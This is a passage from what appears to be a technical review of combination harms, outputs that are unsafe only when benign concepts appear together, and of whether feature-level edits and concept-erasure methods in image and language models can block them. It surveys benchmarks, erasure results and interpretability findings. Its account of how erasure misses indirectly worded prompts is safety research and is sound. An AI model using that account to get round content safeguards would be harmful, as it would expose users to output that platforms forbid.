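# Can feature-level edits block harms that arise only from combinations of benign concepts?

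## What combination harms and feature-level edits are

A combination harm occurs when an AI system's output is harmful even though each part of it would be acceptable alone. The usual example from image generators is a picture of children drinking wine, which shows underage drinking although children, wine and people drinking are all ordinary subjects. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used this example to argue that safeguards built around single concepts, such as nudity or violence, miss harms of this kind. These safeguards have nothing to detect because no concept in the request is objectionable by itself. Similarly, a language model can supply a series of textbook facts that together amount to instructions its developer would never want it to give.

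One kind of proposed remedy is a feature-level edit. Researchers can often find a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, and a feature-level edit weakens that pattern, strengthens it or swaps it for another. This is straightforward, at least in principle, when a concept is unwanted everywhere. Images of children drinking wine are harder to block. An edit that stops a model from drawing wine also spoils its pictures of restaurants and vineyards, and an edit that stops it from drawing children does far more damage. The edit would have to remove the relation between the children and the wine, and it isn't obvious that a model has a single internal pattern for that relation.

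### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give the idea a formal definition. Take a set V of visual concepts v₁, v₂ and so on (the parts), an image generator G, and an ideal safety judgement F that equals 1 for safe content and 0 for unsafe content. The set is a combination harm when

F(vᵢ) = 1 for every vᵢ in V, and F(G(V)) = 0.

Each part passes alone, but the picture the generator makes from all of them fails. The definition allows two or more parts.

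F stands for platform policy plus human judgement, and both change. A child at a table with a bottle of wine might be judged harmful under some policies, but in much of Europe it is a family dinner. Zhang and colleagues accept that new memes and social associations can make a previously innocent pairing harmful, so nobody can list every harmful pairing in advance.

The definition also applies to the image, not the request. Zhang and colleagues count a violation only if the image is unsafe and visibly contains all the requested parts. If a generator is asked for a child with wine and draws only the child, no combination harm has occurred. An unsafe image unrelated to the request doesn't count either.

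Combination harms are different from forbidden concepts hidden behind other words, though people easily confuse the two. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a harmless example of a hidden concept, in which a model that is no longer supposed to draw dogs is asked for "a four-legged pet that barks". The target is still the single concept of a dog, so an edit that captures that concept well enough should work whatever the wording. Nie and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that has lost the name Superman can still produce something very like him when asked for a man, blue tights and a red cape. That request is also an indirect description of one known character. A request for children drinking wine has no hidden target, since every word in it carries its ordinary meaning. Zhang and colleagues accordingly test only ordinary requests made through the ordinary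 interface, which are enough to produce the harm, and exclude obfuscated wording, optimised attack prompts and any access to the model's internals.

The distinction between combination harms and single-concept harms is not always clear. "Underage drinking" is a common phrase, and a model trained on captions may well have a concept for it. If a plain request for a child drinking wine activates that concept, the model represents the harm as a single forbidden concept, which existing methods can target. They have no such target if the model represents only the child, the wine and the drinking. This is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against feature-level edits depends on the answer.

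### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a neural network uses the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt to predict the noise to subtract. Models such as Stable Diffusion do this in a compressed "latent" space, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which lets each region of the image draw on the words relevant to it. Large structures form early and fine detail later, an older observation that Nie and colleagues rely on. So an edit meant to keep a wine glass out of a child's hand probably has to act in the first steps.

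Early diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and then expands it. *TIDE* (2025) traces the move from that design to diffusion transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to patches of an image. FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model often used in this research, is a transformer that processes text and image together. It learns a slightly different quantity, the velocity at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one, but it still removes noise step by step.

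At every layer, these networks compute a long list of numbers for each word or image patch. These numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition. The pattern must predict the concept's presence, and changing the pattern must change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

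Most work treats features as directions. If an activation h has several thousand numbers in it, then it is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and the hypothesis is that

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a fixed direction for one concept and each α measures how strongly that concept is present. On this picture, a scene with a child and a bottle has a large coefficient on the "child" direction and another on the "bottle" direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularising the idea in machine learning. It is an approximation. Barez and colleagues list concepts that follow curves or interact nonlinearly, and they warn that a direction which successfully steers a model need not be the only place where the model holds the concept.

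A sum of this kind also doesn't record how the concepts relate to each other. Adding "child", "wine" and "drink" gives the same total whoever is drinking, so a model that stored only the parts could not distinguish a child drinking wine from a parent drinking wine beside a child. Real models can make this distinction at least some of the time, so they must store more than the parts.

Finding the directions is a problem of its own, because a network seems to hold many more concepts than it has dimensions and therefore has to overlap them (the hypothesis of superposition). The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rewrite an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns h into a much longer list z that consists almost entirely of zeros, and a decoder D rebuilds h from the few entries that remain. In the basic version, training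 minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers or a language model then label each entry after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 and found features for concrete things such as hats and faces.

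Some recent work disputes the need for the extra network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what single neurons contribute to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. If they are right, the feature for "wine" is easier to find, but "child drinking wine" is still a combination of concepts.

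### Two places to edit

A feature-level edit is any change to a model's activations or weights meant to suppress, add or redirect a chosen concept. This definition deliberately includes both methods that first identify an explicit feature and methods that only retrain some weights until the concept stops appearing.

Edits to activations happen while the model runs. The simplest adds a vector v to the activation at some layer, h → h + αv. A common choice for v is the average activation over inputs that have the concept minus the average over inputs that lack it. A positive α then pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. The weights don't change, so an operator can switch the edit off or apply it only when the activations pass some test (a conditional edit).

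Edits to weights are permanent. One example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is PISCES, a method for language models. It passes individual weight vectors through a sparse autoencoder, finds the ones that write the unwanted concept, flips the sign of that concept's coefficients, and puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model. In image generators, developers more often fine-tune the layers that connect words to pictures. Editing a model to stop it from producing a given concept is usually called concept erasure.

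Suppressing a concept, which a safety edit needs to do, can be harder than adding one. When Shabalin and colleagues added sparse-autoencoder features to FLUX.1's activations, the images often changed as intended, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime-style feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features worked in some cases but removed only small details. This was a first attempt using simple addition at a few layers, so it doesn't show the limits of better methods.

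### Four tests of success

An edit against a combination harm should pass four tests.

1. The combination stops appearing. The check is to ask the edited model for children drinking wine many times and count the pictures that show it. Research on single concepts already works this way. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), for instance, generates 100 images per erased concept and runs a detector over them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general formula, the share of images that a classifier still assigns to the erased concept.

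2. The parts survive. Children and wine must still appear when someone asks for them, alone or in harmless company. The loss of such abilities is collateral damage, and standard checks can miss it. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure it on captions from COCO, a general collection of photographs, most of which have little to do with the erased concept. The damage tends to fall close by. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) put five leading erasure techniques through a test of this and found them most vulnerable on visually similar and related concepts. With a combination harm, the closest concepts of all are the parts.

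3. Unseen combinations are covered. Boys drinking beer express the same theme as children drinking wine, and Nie and colleagues note that no established list of risky combinations exists. An edit that blocks only the combinations used to build it will always be behind. Covering other versions of one theme seems a fair demand. Covering themes that nobody thought of is a much larger one, and results on the two should be kept apart.

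4. The result holds under indirect requests. A user may describe a part without naming it, as with the barking pet. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) compared several erasure methods on naturally worded prompts that only implied the concept, and found low robustness even for single concepts. A combination offers more room for this, since any of its parts can be described instead of named.

A model that can no longer draw anything would never show the combination. A count of harmful pictures therefore means little without counts of how often the model draws children properly and how often it draws wine properly. This also applies to unedited models.

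### How TwoHamsters measures the problem

Zhang and colleagues built a test set for combination harms in images called TwoHamsters, named after an animal that is peaceful alone but fights to the death when housed with another. They started from the content policies of OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta and from three earlier academic test sets. They then had a language model propose risky pairs while answering as people of different ages, faiths, occupations and backgrounds, hoping to catch associations the researchers would miss. Experts kept 51 pairs and sorted them into six risk categories, which range from three pairs for harassment and defamation to 14 for hate speech and discrimination. One pair, child and wine bottle, falls under regulated goods and restricted activities. Zhang and colleagues used only pairs because people can check them reliably and it is clear which interaction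 causes the harm.

For each pair, the language model Qwen-Flash wrote sets of three prompts, one for the pair and one for each part alone. This gave about 100,000 candidates in total. A first filter removed about 20,000 near-duplicates. A second used FLUX.1 to generate an image from each remaining prompt and removed about 60,000 whose images did not match the intended concepts well enough. Three expert annotators checked the rest and settled disagreements by majority vote. The final set has 20,073 prompts, including 5,851 for the harmful pairs, 11,702 for single parts and 500 for harmless combinations.

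The audit reports two defence rates because a model can avoid a harmful picture in two quite different ways. The defence rate is the share of harmful-pair prompts on which the model does not produce the harmful combination. It goes up when a model draws both parts harmlessly, and it also goes up when the model forgets the wine. The conditional defence rate is the same figure counted only over images in which both parts appear. If A is the share of images with both parts and C is the conditional defence rate, then the definitions give

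defence rate = (1 − A) + A × C.

The first term is failure to draw what the user asked for. Only the second could reflect anything like safety.

### Ten image models

Zhang and colleagues ran ten text-only models at their default settings, with one image per prompt. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

| Model | Design | Both parts drawn | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
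| SD-v1.4 | U-Net | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% |
| SD-v1.5 | U-Net | 47.97% | 58.71% | 13.93% |
| SD-v2.1 | U-Net | 61.24% | 44.81% | 9.88% |
| SDXL | U-Net | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% |
| Playground-v2.5 | U-Net | 84.01% | 20.36% | 5.21% |
| PixArt-α | Transformer | 82.54% | 21.47% | 4.87% |
| Janus-Pro | Transformer | 74.00% | 30.83% | 6.52% |
| SD-v3.5 | Transformer | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% |
| CogView4 | Transformer | 94.43% | 7.82% | 2.39% |
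| FLUX.1 | Transformer | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% |

FLUX.1 drew both parts 99.35% of the time and avoided the harmful combination 1.57% of the time. SD-v1.4 avoided it 58.54% of the time, mostly because it often failed to draw both parts. By the formula, about 51 of those percentage points are pictures with at least one part missing, and only about 7 are pictures with both parts and no harm. SD-v1.4 also had trouble with harmless combinations, drawing both parts 57.60% of the time, against 99.40% for FLUX.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that follow instructions better are more exposed to combination harms.

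The conditional rate also falls, from nearly 15% to under 1%, so missing parts do not fully explain the drop. One likely reason is that the conditional rate requires only that both parts appear somewhere in the picture. An older model may put a child and a bottle in the same room without connecting them, which counts as a defence even though the model did nothing to avoid harm.

Zhang and colleagues used FLUX.1 to help select the prompts, so the numbers should be read with caution. They dropped prompts whose FLUX.1 picture failed to match the concepts, and the annotators then used the same pictures to check that each prompt gave the intended safe or unsafe result. This selection would partly explain a score near 100% for drawing both parts and near zero for defence.

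The second is the judge, an automatic classifier trained on TwoHamsters itself and used to label pictures as safe or unsafe. Its training images probably showed both parts mostly when the label was "unsafe", so it may have learned to treat the presence of both as the harm, which would lower every conditional rate. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters images but only 0.49 on combinations from Nie and colleagues that were not in its training data.

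The selection effect does not explain the trend, though. SD-v3.5 and CogView4 were not used to choose the prompts, but they still drew both parts more than 93% of the time and had conditional defence rates of about 3% and 2%. In a smaller run of 510 text prompts, OpenAI's newer GPT-image-2 drew both parts in 87.75% of cases and had a conditional defence rate of 4.22%.

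## How a model represents a combination of concepts

FLUX.1 drew both requested concepts in almost every picture, so it evidently has strong internal signals for individual concepts such as children and wine. It may or may not have another signal for the two together. An edit meant to remove the combination but spare the individual concepts needs a signal to act on, and a toy example shows why the signals for the individual concepts aren't enough.

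### Two directions and four pictures

Suppose a model has only two features, "child" and "wine". They lie along perpendicular directions, and each is either 0 or 1. The model represents a child alone as (1, 0), wine alone as (0, 1), both together as (1, 1) and an empty landscape as (0, 0).

Checking whether the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 is enough to detect the pair, since only (1, 1) passes. This test needs no third feature.

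Removing the pair is harder. The usual way to remove a direction u of length 1 is to project it out, h → h − (h·u)u, which sets the activation's component along u to zero. An editor could project out either "wine" or the direction (1, 1)/√2, in which both features grow together.

| Picture | Before | "Wine" projected out | Sum direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
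| Child | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Wine | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Child and wine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Projecting out the "wine" direction breaks up the pair, but it also removes "wine" from every representation of a vineyard. Projecting out the sum of the two concept directions removes the pair completely, but when only one concept is present, it halves that concept and gives the other a negative value.

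Choosing a better direction would not help. Any linear edit M satisfies M(1, 1) = M(1, 0) + M(0, 1), so if it leaves the child alone and the wine alone unchanged, it also leaves the pair unchanged. Adding a fixed vector to the edit makes it possible to change only the pair among these three, but then inputs with neither concept change too. An edit of either kind that applies to every input therefore alters something harmless or does nothing to the combination. A conditional edit can detect the pair and act only on it, because "act only if the sum exceeds 1.5" is not a linear operation.

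This argument is about activations, and later layers could reduce the damage. If those layers drew any concept with a value above 0.4, projecting out the sum direction would work rather well, because it would remove the pair, at (0, 0), but still leave a lone child visible at 0.5. But real features vary in strength, and a fainter child at 0.7 would drop to 0.35 and vanish. We would have to measure how much an edit damages a real generator's pictures, because we can't work it out from the toy example.

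### A separate feature for the pair

Suppose the model also has a third feature, perpendicular to the other two, that is active only when both parts are present. The pair is then (1, 1, 1), while the child alone is (1, 0, 0). Projecting out the third feature doesn't affect any harmless picture of a single part, so it seems like the ideal feature to remove.

However, the edited representation of the pair is (1, 1, 0), which still includes a child and wine. The effect of removing the third feature depends on how later layers use it. If they use it to put the glass in the child's hand, removing it might prevent the harm. If they don't use it, removing it changes nothing. If a refusal depends on it, removing it makes the model less safe.

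Sparse autoencoders are the obvious way to check whether models have such features, but their design affects what they can find. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "Starbucks". Since an ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds features up, it can either give Starbucks its own feature or activate "star" and "coffee" and lose the difference between the company and a text that happens to mention both. A dedicated feature is unhelpful to someone who wants to know what a concept is made of, but it's what a safety editor would want. A dictionary can't have one for every combination, though, because 16,000 features form about 128 million possible pairs.

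Their alternative adds products of features to the reconstruction:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + (similar terms for triples).

The product zᵢzⱼ is zero unless both features are active, so bᵢⱼ acts as a direction for the pair. To limit the number of parameters, all pairs share a small set of underlying directions (64 can be enough), and the extra terms add only about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters on the small language model GPT-2. Across four language models, simple classifiers performed about 8% better on average with the new autoencoders' features. The interaction weights had almost no correlation with how often two features occurred together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary autoencoder features), so they don't just reflect co-occurrence. Pushing activations along the learned interaction directions moved the output towards the compound meaning. Reconstruction error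 stayed about the same, which suggests that ordinary dictionaries already capture much of this information in a less convenient form.

There is also limited evidence that image generators can work without an entry for each combination. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) reports success with new combinations of known concepts in Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model converts a prompt into.

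The toy example assumes that "child" stays at 1 when "wine" is added. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a similar assumption in language models, that "yellow shovel" keeps the features of "shovel" and adds some for "yellow". They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five adjectives, and compared the autoencoder features active at the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original features switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

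Some of this may be an artefact of looking at one layer. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active earlier in the computation, and most of those had faded to around zero at the noun instead of turning strongly negative. Another possible explanation is that a specific feature replaces a general one, but autoencoders designed to reduce that problem showed much the same pattern. Either way, a test that requires "child" and "wine" to be active together could miss a child because the prompt described the child in more detail. These results are for adjectives modifying a noun, so the size of the effect may differ for two objects in a scene.

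The later layers might also treat two features together differently from the sum of their separate effects. For a behaviour g, the interaction between two features is

g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither).

If a harm score replaces g, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, a combination harm gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The harm comes entirely from the interaction, since neither part contributes any alone.

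In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions of this kind in three language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed many subsets of them and recorded the change in the model's behaviour. They then tried to predict the effect of removing new subsets, using either the sum of single-feature effects or that sum plus a term for every pair. The pair terms improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, but the sum alone already ranked them well. Average rank correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

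For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the best additive prediction typically left about 2% of the variance unexplained, compared with a third if the behaviour depended purely on two features being present together. The tasks tested, such as copying, grammar and factual recall, did not involve harm. Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where adding terms for pairs of features raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Interactions are therefore measurable, but adding up the effects of individual features is a good approximation for much of what a language model does. This makes it less likely that every combination has a large, separate signal.

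### Who is holding the wine

The test for a sum above 1.5 also wrongly flags an ordinary family dinner, because a child sitting beside an adult who holds the wine gives (1, 1). A feature that is active whenever both parts appear is also active for the dinner. To distinguish the dinner from underage drinking, the model needs binding, the information about which attribute or action belongs to which object.

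The best-known early evidence, which was discouraging, concerned CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers (embeddings) that are similar for a picture and its caption. Early Stable Diffusion models use CLIP's text network to process prompts. In 2022 Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP often behaves like a bag of words, representing the concepts in a picture but not their arrangement. For example, it often matches a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle to a caption about a blue square and an orange triangle.

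Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, repeated this kind of test on three sets of artificial scenes. CLIP chose the right caption 50% to 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained linear probes on the image and text embeddings separately. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and each one was trained to identify a particular object's attribute, such as the colour of the cube. They tested the probes on scenes with pairings of object and attribute that were absent from the training scenes. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on images and at least 99% on text, where guessing gives 12% or 25%.

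No probe could score this well if the embeddings were plain sums of concepts, so CLIP must store some information about which attributes belong to which objects. The scores probably overstate how much, though. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to register attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on those still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. The scenes were also uncluttered, and "the cube is red" is a simpler relation than "the child is drinking from the glass". Even so, CLIP's failure lay largely in the comparison between image and caption. A single linear transformation of the text embeddings markedly improved the matching without changing the encoders.

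A vision transformer splits an image into small patches, so binding in images also requires linking the patches that make up one object, such as a child. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe could use the activations of two patches to predict whether they belonged to the same object. Most pairs don't, so a probe that always predicts "different" scores 72.6%. The best probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images alone, and 82.9% on CLIP. It reached only 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches, so the ability seems to depend on how the model is trained.

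The successful probe had the form σ(xᵀAy + b), where x and y are the activations of the two patches, A is a learned matrix and σ turns the result into a probability. This probe multiplies the two activations together, and it did significantly better than a linear probe, which can only add up evidence from each patch. Binding here is a relation between positions, whereas the usual feature-level edit subtracts the same direction at every position.

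An editor could try to remove the binding signal, since Li and colleagues found it in a small subspace of the activations. But when they removed it, the model got worse at its other tasks. Without such a signal, an image generator would probably mix up whose hands were whose in every picture, harmful or not. Li and colleagues also describe earlier work on language models that suggests a more precise option. In those models, a small code ties a person to an attribute, and editing the code reassigns the attribute to someone else. A similar edit could in principle reassign the glass to the parent, but the editor would still need a way to detect when to apply it.

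Another idea is to give each object its own representation, called a slot, so that an editor could find the child and everything attached to it in one place. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, compared current slot methods with ordinary patch features by connecting both to language models and asking questions about images. The patch features did better in almost every comparison. In one set-up, they scored 67.4 on a test of locating a described object, against 45.1 for the best slot method. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 in one method didn't close the gap. With patch features, however, irrelevant parts of the image still interfered with the answers, which Dey and colleagues traced mainly to the language model. A system can therefore have good binding information in its visual features and still mix things up in later processing.

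### The search for an unsafe state in FLUX.1

Zhang and colleagues, who built TwoHamsters, looked for a signal of the harm itself in FLUX.1's attention maps, which show the regions of a picture that draw on each word of the prompt. The maps showed where the individual concepts appeared but no distinct pattern for the harmful relation between them.

Zhang and colleagues then compared CLIP embeddings of harmful combinations with embeddings of pictures of single parts. In a two-dimensional plot, the combinations lay near or between the clusters for their parts and did not form a clearly separate unsafe cluster. They were also close to text describing the parts, but not necessarily to text describing explicit harm. The team concludes that the model combines the requested concepts without representing the harmful meaning of the combination as a separate state.

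The missing cluster is weak evidence. The toy example predicts the same result, because (1, 1) lies at 45 degrees to each of the two part directions, yet the sum test identifies it every time. An attention map also has no obvious place to show the harm, since no word in the prompt names it. Similarity scores of this kind failed to detect the arrangement of coloured shapes when a probe could find it. The embeddings also come from CLIP, a different network from the one that generated the pictures.

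A more direct test would be to train a probe on FLUX.1's own activations and evaluate it on unseen combinations. Zhang and colleagues may still be right. Training rewards an image generator for producing pictures that fit their captions, which doesn't require judging whether the scene is acceptable.

### A dangerous mixture in a language model

Chat models differ in this respect because developers train them to refuse some requests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a refusal by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The request was for an advertisement about cleaning with two common household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model would write an advertisement for either product alone but refused to write one for both.

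To trace the refusal, they used an approximate copy of the model that replaces some of its internal components with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then worked backwards from the first word of the refusal to the features that contributed to it. They found features for each product and for cleaning, and also a group of features for the danger of mixing these products. That group fed into more general features for harmful requests, which in turn fed into features for refusing.

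They checked this account by suppressing groups of features in the original model:

- Without the features for the danger of mixing, the model complied with the request, though it eventually added a warning.
- Without the general features for harmful requests, it no longer refused immediately, but it produced something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement. The specific knowledge of the danger was still there.

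This is the third feature of the toy example, found in a working model. It represents knowledge that the pair is dangerous, so removing it makes the model less safe. A developer could make this mistake by searching for "the feature that responds to this combination" and erasing it.

Another case in the same work shows that features for the parts of a combination can't always trigger refusal. Features for a dangerous object and for a request for instructions were active, but the feature for making the object was not yet active, and the model began to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated that combined feature, the model could refuse at once. Activating only the object features never made refusal the most likely response, at any strength they tried.

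It is uncertain how far this extends to other combinations. Many printed warnings describe the danger of mixing these cleaners, so the model had ample opportunity to learn it as a single concept. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn many specific kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that later training connects these to a general feature for harmful requests. If so, a combination that nobody has written about may have no feature for later training to connect. Their method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

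Even when a model's activations encode that a combination is harmful, that signal may have little influence on the model's behaviour. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that harmful combinations can be detected almost perfectly from the activations of vision-language models (an AUC of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but along directions that do not control refusal. A direction that identifies children drinking wine nearly every time might therefore be useful to a separate monitoring safeguard, but a developer who wants to edit that direction still has to check whether doing so changes the model's output.

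## What happens when one of the parts is erased

Erasing one of the parts is an obvious first thing to try against a combination harm, because a generator that can't draw wine can't draw children drinking it, and developers already have many methods for removing a single concept from an image model. In the previous section's toy projection, removing "wine" broke up the pair but also removed the wine from the vineyard. In real models, how much harmless content is lost depends partly on the method. The main methods retrain the model, rewrite some of its weights in a single calculation, or suppress features while the image forms.

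### Training a model against its own prediction

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs only the name of the concept and no pictures, because the model's own knowledge supplies the training signal. To erase wine, a developer would repeat these steps:

1. Copy the model, freeze the original and leave the copy trainable.
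2. Start generating an image of "wine" with the copy, and stop partway.
3. Have the frozen original predict the noise in this unfinished image twice, once with the prompt "wine" and once with no prompt.
4. Take the difference between the two predictions, which estimates what "wine" contributes, and subtract it from the prediction made without a prompt.
5. Adjust the copy so that its own prediction for "wine" moves towards the result.

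In symbols, the copy learns to predict

ε(x, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)],

where ε is the original model's noise prediction, x is the unfinished image, t is the step, c is the concept and η is the strength of the edit. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of the bracketed difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD reverses the sign. The training loss, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is the squared distance between the copy's prediction and this target.

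The developer also has to choose which weights to train. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it mainly affects requests that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and suppresses the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' pictures lost aspects of it too. For wine, ESD-x would probably miss requests that describe the drink without naming it, and ESD-u would do more damage to other concepts.

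"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" used ESD-u to erase ten types of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other nine. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the images generated from prompts for it, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine types also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns worked almost perfectly but reduced recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches mostly failed, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings.

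Increasing η makes the trade-off steeper. In a separate test on nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but increased the loss in classification accuracy on ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

Later work criticised ESD for similar reasons. *All but One* (2023) reports that it replaces the erased concept with completely unrelated ones and disturbs the spatial layout of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) points out that the method focuses on the target and does not account for related concepts. This is because its loss has no term for anything the developer wants to keep.

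### Rewriting the cross-attention weights

UCE, the method introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), does include such a term. It edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer, both of which multiply the embedding of each word in the prompt. One produces the word's key, which helps determine which regions of the image draw on the word. The other produces its value, the information those regions receive. Changing these matrices can make the word "wine" deliver the information for "water".

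The developer draws up a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. If W₀ is one of the original matrices, the new matrix W minimises

Σ ‖Wc − W₀c\*‖² (over c in E) + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² (over c in P).

The first sum is small when every unwanted concept c produces the output that its replacement c\* used to produce. The second is small when every preserved concept produces the same output as before. Both sums are quadratic in W, so a formula gives the best matrix directly. The edit needs no training and takes less than a minute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in the objective, which helps with preservation and guarantees that the formula has a solution.

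On the same ten types of object, UCE reduced recognition of the erased type from 78.2% to 2.6% and left the others at 79.8%, even with an empty list P. It could also erase 100 artists' styles with little loss of general quality, but erasing 500 badly damaged the model.

UCE's objective has no term for a pair of concepts. A developer could put "child drinking wine" in E and "child" and "wine" in P, but UCE would treat these as three independent entries. Because W is linear, the edit could act only on the difference between the embedding of "wine" in that phrase and the embedding of "wine" alone. It would also affect any harmless prompt that shared this difference.

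Gandikota and colleagues found a related problem when they used UCE to reduce bias. The model drew men in about half of its pictures of "a person" but in 88% of its pictures of "a successful person", although neither "successful" nor "person" specifies a gender. They acknowledge that effects like this are hard to correct one word at a time.

### Suppressing features while the image forms

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, leave the weights alone. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion, using every denoising step, and then look for the features that belong to the unwanted concept. Each feature gets a score:

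score = (its share of total feature activity on images of the concept) − (its share on other images).

A feature that is active for every picture scores near zero. Few features score highly, and the method selects an average of about two features per object.

During generation, the autoencoder encodes the activation at each position in the image. If a selected feature is more active than its average, the method multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the image away from the concept. All other features keep their values. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, and the method adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that this loss doesn't degrade the image. The procedure slows generation by about 10%.

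SAeUron is therefore a conditional edit, but its condition concerns one feature at a time. It can detect wine and suppress it, but it will do so whether the wine is in a restaurant or in a child's hand. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that an autoencoder trained without labels may spread one concept over several features, making the concept harder to remove completely.

Cywiński and Deja compared the methods on UnlearnCanvas, a test set with 20 types of object and 50 artistic styles. When the target was an object, UCE removed it 94% of the time, ESD 92% and SAeUron 84%. The other objects remained recognisable in 90% of pictures with SAeUron, but in only 56% with ESD and 39% with UCE. UCE's inventors had reported much less damage. The tests used different objects and differently trained models, so low damage in one does not reliably predict low damage in another.

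### Erasure on harmful pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods on the ten harmful pairs from TwoHamsters with the most prompts, using SDXL and each method's default settings, and averaged the results. The table below leaves out COGFD, which is designed for combinations and covered in the next section. Two methods only add text, either a system prompt or a negative prompt that steers generation away from a description. RECE extends UCE by searching for other embeddings that still produce the target and removing those too. KSCU, by several of the same researchers, concentrates on key steps of the denoising process.

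| Method | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Both parts drawn | Harmless combinations drawn | Single concepts drawn | Unrelated concepts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.75% | 6.22% | 81.28% | 89.80% | 95.93% | 88.52% |
| System prompt | 26.60% | 8.53% | 78.61% | 91.60% | 96.49% | 78.22% |
| Negative prompt | 34.12% | 9.82% | 71.44% | 83.60% | 94.47% | 71.75% |
| ESD | 39.87% | 14.89% | 66.85% | 88.60% | 93.31% | 71.85% |
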